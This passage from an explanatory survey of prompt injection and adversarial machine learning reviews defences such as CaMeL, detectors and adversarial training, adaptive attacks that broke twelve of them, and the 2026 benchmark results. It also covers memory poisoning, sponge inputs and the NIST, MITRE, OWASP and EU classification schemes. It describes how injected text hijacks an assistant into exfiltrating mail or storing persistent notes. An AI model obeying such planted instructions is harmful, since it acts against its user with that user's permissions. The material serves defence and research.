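The simplest defences against injection change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds marks that distinguish trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. In the example, the model would read Anna's request again after the newsletter.

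A developer can also train the model to give some instructions priority over others. The defences StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this by fine-tuning a model on attacks paired with the answers it should have given. One example could be Bob's email with the newsletter in it, paired with an ordinary message to Bob without "pineapple". This is adversarial training, and here too the model may learn to resist only attacks like those it has seen.

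Detectors check the text without changing the model. Most are classifiers trained on ordinary text and known injections. Injections in email are hard to detect because email is full of legitimate instructions. If Bob writes "please put the room number in your reply", Anna may want the assistant to do it. A detector strict enough to stop every planted request would also block some of Bob's, which is the old trade-off between false negatives and false positives. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, adds that even a detector with a 99% success rate fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

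Data Sentinel detects injections by giving a model the outside text along with an order to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't return the key, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the assistant a second time, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If Anna's assistant tries to send an email in the second run too, the newsletter must be the cause, since nobody asked for an email in that run.

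### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

All these defences depend on a model telling instructions and data apart. In 2023, Willison proposed a design that doesn't, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It uses one model that has tools but never sees outside text, and another that reads outside text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this design. For Anna's request, it would work as follows:

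1. The planning model sees only what Anna typed. It writes a short program that fetches Bob's latest email, has the reading model find an address in it, and sends the agenda to that address.
2. The reading model receives the email and may return only an email address. "Pineapple" isn't one, so the newsletter's request has no effect.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a tag to every value, which records where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it is untrusted.
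4. Before the program sends anything, the software checks a policy, for instance that the recipient must be trusted. If Bob's new address isn't on Anna's list, the software asks her.

The last two steps deal with a gap in Willison's original design. The newsletter's author can't change the plan, but he might get the reading model to return his own address instead of Bob's. Without the tags, the agenda would then go to him.

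Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that CaMeL checks each step only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at the very end. Their extension examines the whole plan before it runs. It labels each value as trustworthy or not, and a value computed from several others takes the label of the least trustworthy one. It then tests the plan against rules such as

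AG(send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

where AG means "at every step, on every path the program could take". Anna's plan would break this rule. The planning model then learns which path failed and can try to repair the plan, perhaps by adding a step that asks for her approval. The check has to allow for loops that run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection, as its designers acknowledge. Someone has to write and update the policies, and a user who is asked for approval too often may start to approve everything. The design also protects actions better than information. If Anna had asked for a summary of the email, the newsletter could still have made the summary false. She also can no longer tell her assistant to follow whatever instructions Bob's email contains, because the plan has to exist before any model reads the email.

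Other designs also give up some of what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Microsoft's FIDES also controls where information may flow, according to PYMNTS in *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A plain sandbox, which limits the programs and network connections an agent can use, is less precise. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox lets the agent send email at all, an injected instruction can make it send private data in an email that looks normal.

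### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Researchers had learned from work on image classifiers to test a defence with attacks designed for it. Nasr and colleagues found that most researchers working on language models had stopped doing this. Designers instead tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose programs not adapted to the defence.

They chose twelve defences and attacked each with a method suited to it. The automated attacks all repeat the same loop, in which a program proposes some text, scores the result, selects the best attempts and uses them to propose better ones. In one version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts. In another, the attacking model itself learns from its successes by reinforcement learning. The table gives the success rates:

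| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
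| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret test | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Secret test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents that use tools. Nasr and colleagues used the same benchmark but replaced its fixed attacks with their own.

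They also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. In attacks on image models, by contrast, simple programs had always done better than people.

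The researchers gave the attacker generous computing power to find out whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. Their success rates therefore don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. None of the twelve defences limits what an agent can do after it has read hostile content, as CaMeL does, so the results are not evidence against that approach.

### Success rates in 2026

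Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These results have improved a great deal, but they depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker adapts.

The security firm Gray Swan ran an adaptive attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. According to VentureBeat, the attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded in over 99% of cases, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in The Decoder, reports success rates of up to 92% for attacks on competing models.

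The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 shows that the success of prompt injection also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts in one coding environment produced no successes. When the agent operated windows and buttons on a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

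By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced the older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had almost reached the top score. It developed the new one with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. TechFeed describes it as 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks that work on many systems, so the attacker seems to draw on a prepared stock and not to adapt to the model in front of him. Schneier on Security, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), quotes these results from the system card:

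| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not quoted | 20.0% |

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between two versions of Opus is real progress, since both figures come from the same test. Neither can be fairly compared with the 63% for Opus 4.5, because the attacker in that case had more attempts and adapted.

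Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The Decoder covered this result under the hopeful title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the true success rate could still be about 2%. The article also mentions that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

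Results from other 2026 tests look worse. On LivePI, a benchmark for indirect injection, attack success rates in May ranged from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, which gives a single rate for each model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted instructions typed into a chat better than those that arrived through tools and outside content, which are the kind Anna's assistant has to deal with.

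An attack success rate of 0.2% is low for one user, but an attacker can target many users at once, as spammers do with similarly low success rates. If the rate held in ordinary use, one unmodified email sent to 100,000 assistants would take over about 200 of them.

### How much of this the early work foreshadowed

Nasr and colleagues regard jailbreaks and prompt injections, with good reason, as instances of the same problems that adversarial machine learning had already studied for a decade. The attacker writes the input, as a spammer does, and can refine it by trial and error. Lowd and Meek's spammer tested his messages on his own Hotmail account, and an attacker today can practise on the same commercial assistant his victim uses. In the attacks on detectors, the attacker's program received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, the kind of output that made models easy to copy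 in 2016.

Defences also still fail when the attacker knows how they work. MELON stopped about a quarter of attacks by a program that had no information about it. Given a description of MELON, the program soon found text that was harmless whenever the request was for a summary, and MELON then stopped only 5% of attacks.

Prompt injection even has a counterpart to padding spam with good words. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a routine step that company policy required before the user's own task. This wording makes the text look legitimate to a detector and relevant to the model. The comparison isn't exact, because each good word lowered a message's spam score by some amount whatever the message was about, while these sentences work through their meaning.

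The early work is much less useful for understanding what happens after an attack succeeds. A spam filter sorts mail into two folders, so a spammer can at worst get a message put in the wrong one. An injected sentence can make a model write anything it is capable of writing or use any tool it has access to. The attacker may not even need a plan, since in the Bing Chat experiment he stated a goal and the model devised the conversation.

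The victim also has more to lose. When a spam filter fails, its user has to read some spam or misses a message. Anna's assistant acts with her permissions, so an attacker who controls it can read what she can read and write to her contacts in her name. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, a case with no equivalent in the spam research.

One gap in the Berkeley taxonomy, attacks that make a finished model fail on legitimate inputs, now has examples too. Greshake and colleagues describe several. Text on a web page can make a chatbot corrupt its own search queries, hide certain sources or waste time on a pointless task, so the user's ordinary question gets a useless answer.

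The people who discovered prompt injection didn't start from the literature on attacks against machine learning. Goodside was experimenting with GPT-3, and Willison recognised a mistake he knew from databases. Willison mentioned research on adversarial inputs only as further reading.

### Evasion or a software flaw?

If prompt injection is a kind of evasion, the model has made an error, and the remedy is a model that makes fewer errors. Willison's name for it implies that the software is at fault, because the developer has mixed commands with data. SQL injection has a complete remedy that keeps the two separate, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for, say, a username, and sends the username separately. The database then treats the username as data, even if it looks like a command.

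Willison hoped in 2022 that language models might get separate inputs for instructions and data. Four days after naming the attack, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were then designed.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Its technical director for platforms research, who publishes as David C, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that it leads developers to expect a fix. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token, and defences that mark or prioritise instructions try to impose a distinction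 that the technology lacks. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. Developers can normally repair such a program, but David C doubts that anyone can repair a language model. He advises developers to limit what the model can do, and to use another technology if they can't accept the remaining risk.

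His argument about tokens shows that nothing guarantees the boundary, but it doesn't rule out training a model to respect the boundary nearly always. The results for Opus 5 suggest that training can achieve quite a lot. For a bank or a hospital, though, the lack of a guarantee may matter most.

CaMeL suggests that both views are partly right. It resembles a parameterised query because its plan is fixed before any data arrive, and the data can only supply values. Developers can therefore stop the system from mixing commands and data, even though they can't stop the model from doing so. David C himself recommends safeguards of this kind and cites CaMeL as one of the first. An attacker can still cause the model that reads the data to return the wrong address or a false summary, which is a form of evasion for which nobody has a complete remedy.

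Nasr and colleagues also take a position between the two. They class prompt injection with adversarial examples, but conclude that testing defences for language models is more like computer security, where experts find specialised attacks by hand.

### Memory and retrieved documents

An attack can outlast the conversation if the assistant keeps notes about its users or looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents before it answers, as many do. Greshake and colleagues gave their test assistant a simple memory and exposed it to a web page with a harmless injection, which made it talk like a pirate. The injected text also made the assistant save part of the attack as a note. In a new session, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation. It then read the note and came under the attacker's control again.

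The newsletter could cause Anna's assistant to record that she likes the word "pineapple" in her messages. The assistant might then use the word for months after she has deleted Bob's email.

The division between training time and test time doesn't fit this attack well. The assistant's answer to an input x can be written as f(x, M), where f is the trained model and M is everything in its memory. An ordinary injection changes x, and a poisoning attack changes f through the training data. This attack uses one input to change M, which affects the answers to later inputs that the attacker has no part in. By the strict definition it is a test-time attack, because nobody has retrained the model, but its effect on Anna is much like that of poisoned training data. Attacks on SpamBayes were similarly hard to place, though slower to take effect, since each message the filter judged could become part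 of its next training set.

If a company lets its assistant search a shared folder, an attacker who gets one file into the folder can influence every answer that draws on that file. The attacker doesn't need the 250 documents that it took to plant a backdoor in a language model's weights, because the assistant reads the file directly instead of learning from it in training. If several applications share a memory, an attacker can also use text saved by one of them to take over the others.

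However, memory is easier to clean than a trained model. Anna can open the list of notes, find the one about pineapples and delete it, whereas nobody can look through billions of weights for a backdoor. But she has to know something is wrong, and the note looks like one of her own preferences. A system such as CaMeL would have to save each note with the tag that records its origin. Otherwise, a stranger's text goes into the memory marked as untrusted and comes out as something Anna seems to have said.

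## The taxonomies in use today, 2020–2026

People who defend learning systems now classify attacks with newer schemes than the Berkeley taxonomy, four of which are described below. NIST standardises terms, MITRE follows an intrusion step by step, OWASP ranks risks for software developers, and the European Union has written two of the oldest kinds of attack into law.

### NIST's common vocabulary

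The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidelines on attacks against AI systems in January 2024 and a revised edition in March 2025. The revised edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has the same main title as Huang and colleagues' 2011 paper. NIST's page for the report lists no later edition.

NIST divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as spam filters, and generative ones, which produce text or images. The division depends partly on use, since a language model that sorts mail into folders is doing a predictive task.

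For predictive systems, NIST classifies attacks by when the attacker acts, what he wants, what he can do and what he knows. He may want to violate the system's integrity, availability or privacy. His capabilities can include control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the test inputs, and query access to the model. NIST also lists a "label limit" as a capability, although it is a restriction under which the attacker can't choose the labels of his training examples. The attackers of SpamBayes worked under this limit. Between white-box and black-box attackers, NIST places "grey-box" ones, who might know the design of a network but not its weights.

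The generative taxonomy adds a capability called resource control, the power to alter documents or web pages that the model will read. The newsletter's author has resource control because Anna's assistant reads the newsletter, whereas someone typing a jailbreak needs only query access.

NIST also adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the owner has placed on the system's outputs. A jailbroken model may still work quickly, answer accurately and reveal nobody's secrets, so none of the three older goals describes the attack. The restrictions exist largely to protect other people from what the user might do with the answer. NIST doesn't specify which uses count as misuse, because developers forbid different things and attackers use much the same methods whatever is forbidden.

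Most of the other terms have a counterpart in the Berkeley papers:

| NIST, 2025 | Berkeley, 2006–2011 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training-time attack | Causative attack | Now includes tampering with the model or its code |
| Deployment-time attack | Exploratory attack | Very little |
| Integrity violation | Integrity violation | Any output that serves the attacker, not only a false negative |
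| Availability breakdown | Availability violation | Explicitly includes delay |
| Privacy compromise | Privacy violation, added in 2011 | Includes stealing the model itself |
| Attacker's knowledge and capabilities | Discussed, but not axes | Now dimensions of the taxonomy |
| "Targeted", in the names of some attacks | Targeted or indiscriminate | No longer an axis |
| Resource control | None | New |
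| Misuse | None | New |

NIST seems to have inherited these terms secondhand. It credits earlier classifications to *Wild Patterns*, which built on the Berkeley work, and to a framework by Suciu and colleagues, but it doesn't cite Barreno and colleagues. It also describes Kearns and Li's 1988 paper as an early example of evasion, although their adversary corrupts training examples, not test inputs.

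The loss of specificity as an axis has left some confusion over the word "targeted". NIST's document is meant to standardise terminology, but it uses the word in two senses that researchers already confuse. In "targeted poisoning", the attacker wants errors on a few particular inputs, as in the Berkeley papers. In "targeted" evasion, the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives.

NIST also says that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The red herring attack of 2006 is a counterexample, because the worm's author chose the tokens in both the copies that Polygraph learned from and the later copies.

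### What NIST's scheme is good for

The 2025 edition gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.018 for direct prompt injection. Vassilev, the report's lead author, expects the index to help companies build products that check compliance and to help universities design courses. A buyer could also ask a supplier which of the listed attacks it has tested against.

An identifier doesn't fully specify an attack, however. NISTAML.018 appears under all four goals for generative systems because the same technique can make a model unavailable, inaccurate or dangerous, or cause it to leak private data. A supplier who has tested whether injected text can extract private data may know little about whether it can stop the system from working.

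The categories are also very broad. As a real-world example of evasion, NIST cites attacks on ID.me, a face recognition service that American states used to check claims for unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else. In a later case, prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. NIST puts these people in the same category as researchers who use gradients to change pixels, but training a network to withstand tiny pixel changes may do nothing to protect it against physical disguises.

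NIST says its report isn't exhaustive and leaves out conventional attacks on the computers that run AI systems. The report also deliberately doesn't cover how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, given the attacks and the weaknesses of the available defences. NIST adds that researchers' results on defences are "routinely incomparable" because they lack reliable common benchmarks. A hospital can therefore use the taxonomy to learn what to look for, but not to judge how likely an attack is or which defence to buy.

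NIST also compares the flaw behind prompt injection with the one behind SQL injection, a comparison that David C of the British National Cyber Security Centre later called dangerous.

### Following the intruder with MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the American government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks. ATLAS is its counterpart for attacks on AI. Both sort attacks by tactics, which are an intruder's immediate aims, and list the techniques for each.

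The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, of which 14 correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, getting some way to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, preparing an attack against it. An attack on Anna's assistant might go through six of the 16:

| Tactic | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finds out which assistant Anna's company uses |
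| AI Model Access | Opens his own account with the same assistant |
| AI Attack Staging | Tries different wordings until one works |
| Initial Access | Gets the text into a newsletter that reaches Anna |
| Persistence | Has the assistant save the instruction as a note |
| Exfiltration | Has the assistant send him her mail |

A defender can stop this attack at any step the intruder needs. Better training might make the assistant ignore the newsletter, but a rule that Anna must approve mail to strangers would block the last step even if the training failed. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS this way to study OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The study mapped the sequence of techniques in attacks to look for "chokepoints", techniques that attackers depend on.

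ATLAS covers reconnaissance and exfiltration, which the Berkeley taxonomy does not, but it obscures the distinction that the Berkeley group put first, between attacks on training and attacks on a trained model. Its AI Attack Staging tactic includes training a substitute model, poisoning the target and crafting adversarial inputs. The intruder uses all three to prepare an attack, but poisoning and adversarial inputs are different problems for the defender, since cleaning the training data does nothing against an input crafted after training.

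ATLAS also uses the word "evasion" more narrowly than researchers do. Its Defense Evasion tactic covers avoiding detection by security software that uses AI, such as a malware detector. Researchers also count a sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign as evasion, but the tactic doesn't cover it because the car's classifier isn't security software.

MITRE grades the evidence for each technique, from lowest to highest, as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, while "realized" requires use in a real incident. The grades help a defender with a limited budget to separate laboratory attacks from those that criminals have carried out. But they reflect recorded cases, so they can be a poor guide to how often a technique is used. MITRE rates searching journals and conference papers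 for details of a victim's AI as only feasible, although this is among the easiest things an attacker can do and seldom leaves a trace.

The catalogue changes quickly. In September 2025, it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. A month later, MITRE added a tactic for moving between systems, partly because agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. MITRE (2026) has since switched to monthly releases, and reported in May that one project had helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends that software teams assess ATLAS for threat modelling. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) argues that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". But a long catalogue can also become a checklist if a team doesn't ask which techniques matter for its own system.

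### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. In 2023 it published a similar list for software built on language models, which it later revised as *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. Practitioners propose the entries and rank them by judgement. Prompt injection is first in both editions, and data and model poisoning is fourth in the 2025 edition.

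Several entries describe weaknesses in the software around a model. One is "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. If Anna uses her assistant only to summarise mail, removing its ability to send mail limits what an injected instruction can do. The Berkeley taxonomy classifies what the attacker does, so it doesn't cover excessive agency, which is a mistake by the developer.

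In December 2025, OWASP added a separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goal, and its sixth is the poisoning of memory and context. The sixth entry covers the planted note in Anna's assistant, but it overlaps with the first. The newsletter hijacks the assistant's goal when it makes the assistant write the note, and the note hijacks the goal again in a later conversation.

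A developer can read the lists in an afternoon, and they suggest where to start. Their ranking is harder to use as evidence. Practitioners consider a highly ranked risk serious, but that may be because they have seen it often, expect it to do a lot of harm or have read a lot about it. The ranking also doesn't show how often an attack works.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Many systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness count as high-risk. Under Article 15(5), the protection of high-risk systems must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

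The Act therefore names attacks at both training time and test time. It defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", which raises the old question of whether prompt injection is evasion. If an assistant follows instructions in a newsletter, a lawyer could argue either that it has made a mistake or that it has done what language models do with instructions. The answer may not matter much, because the general requirement already covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's outputs, and the newsletter's author is such a third party. A jailbreak is harder to fit under that requirement, because the attacker may be an authorised user.

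These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for those that are part of products already subject to EU safety rules.

The article also sets no measurable standard. Nobody knows how to make an image classifier fully resistant to adversarial examples, so a supplier can't promise complete protection, and "where appropriate" leaves open how much is enough. A company that follows Article 15(5) will know which kinds of attack to consider, but will have to find tests and thresholds elsewhere. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is meant to help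 the people who write technical standards for the Act.

### Inputs that waste computation

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) described a general attack using sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. The attack belongs in the exploratory availability cells of the Berkeley taxonomy, which were nearly empty in 2010.

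One way to do this is to exploit how language models divide text into tokens. A common word may be a single token, while a meaningless string of the same length may take several. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it reads or writes, plus some that grows with the square of the number of tokens. Two equally long messages can therefore require very different amounts of computation. An input that makes a translation program produce a very long answer requires even more.

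Another way is to exploit chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Many units in a network output zero for a typical input, but fewer do for a sponge example, so the chip can skip fewer multiplications.

The attacker can search for such inputs without knowing the model's weights. He sends a set of inputs, measures how long each takes, combines and alters the slowest, and repeats. Query-based evasion attacks work similarly, but look for a wrong answer instead of a slow one. Shumailov and colleagues increased energy consumption by a factor of 10 to 200, with far larger effects on language models than on image classifiers. They proposed that operators set an energy limit based on ordinary inputs and stop any computation that exceeds it. However, a limit strict enough to stop most sponges may also interrupt a legitimate user with an unusual document.

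Reasoning models made the problem worse because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and write more for harder tasks, so the amount of work depends on what the text asks as well as on its length. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *OverThink* by planting a decoy, such as a planning puzzle, in a web page that a model would read to answer somebody's question. The model worked on the decoy as well as the question and still gave a suitable answer.

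On one set of questions, the models generated up to 18 times as much reasoning as normal, and on another up to 46 times. If a question normally takes 500 tokens of reasoning, a 46-fold increase means 23,000. The user waits longer, and the company that runs the application usually pays for each token. Safety filters are unlikely to flag the exchange, because both the puzzle and the answer are harmless.

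In the Berkeley group's games, the cost C(x, f(x), y) is zero whenever the answer is right, however long it took. A simple repair is to add the price of the computation:

total cost = Σ [C(x, f(x), y) + c·t(x)], summed over every (x, y) in E

Here t(x) is the time the model takes, or the number of tokens it uses, to process x, and c is the cost per unit. An ordinary evasion attack raises the first term and a sponge example raises the second.

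The newer schemes include these attacks. NIST lists "energy-latency attacks" as availability attacks on predictive systems, and separately describes prompt injections that tell a generative model to do a slow task before it answers. In 2025, OWASP replaced its 2023 entry for denial of service with "unbounded consumption", which also covers running up a victim's bill and copying a model through a large number of queries. This grouping is sensible for a developer, since limiting queries helps against all of them, but it combines attacks with quite different aims.

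### Ten attacks on the three old axes

The table places ten attacks from this history in the Berkeley taxonomy. An asterisk marks a forced entry, where the attack fits only if we stretch the definition.

| Attack | Influence | Specificity | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good words added to spam | Exploratory | Indiscriminate | Integrity |
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Causative | Indiscriminate | Availability |
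| Red herrings in a worm | Causative | Targeted | Integrity |
| Adversarial image | Exploratory | Targeted | Integrity* |
| Backdoor | Causative | Indiscriminate* | Integrity* |
| Web-scale poisoning | Causative | Either | Integrity or availability* |
| Jailbreak | Exploratory | Either | Integrity* |
| Indirect prompt injection | Exploratory | Either | Any* |
| Memory poisoning | Exploratory* | Targeted | Any* |
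| Input that wastes computation | Exploratory | Either | Availability |

The three attacks from before 2010 fit easily, as expected, since the Berkeley group had attacks like these in mind. Six of the seven later attacks need at least one forced entry, usually for the security violation.

An integrity violation originally meant that the system accepts a harmful input. A photograph of a dog isn't harmful, so a network that labels it "ostrich" has produced neither a false negative nor a false positive. The same is true of a network with a backdoor that makes it classify stop signs as speed limit signs. NIST gets around this by counting any output that serves the attacker as an integrity violation, but this makes the category so wide that it no longer indicates what kind of error to look for.

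Web-scale poisoning is hard to classify because it is a method of delivery, and the attacker can choose what the poison does. One of Carlini and colleagues' attacks made a safety filter flag a harmless picture, which is an availability violation under the Berkeley definitions of 2010. Indirect injection is just as open-ended, since the attacker can use the planted text to request a false summary, a useless answer or a copy of somebody's mail.

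Backdoors are hard to classify by specificity for another reason: the scale runs from one input to many and has no position for an attack that works on almost any input, but only when the attacker chooses. The attacker can cause an error on almost any input by adding the trigger, as in an indiscriminate attack. Inputs without the trigger are unaffected, so the victim sees a system that works normally, as in a targeted attack.

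Only memory poisoning is hard to classify as a training-time or test-time attack, because it affects how the assistant responds to later inputs without changing the model's weights. If we regard the assistant's memory as part of what it has learned, the attack is causative and no longer an exception.

A jailbreak and an indirect injection that makes an assistant write something harmful can have identical rows in the table. A company can respond to the jailbreak by closing the user's account, but doing so after the injection might punish the victim. The Berkeley axes don't record who is attacking whom, because with spam the sender was always the attacker and the recipient always the victim.
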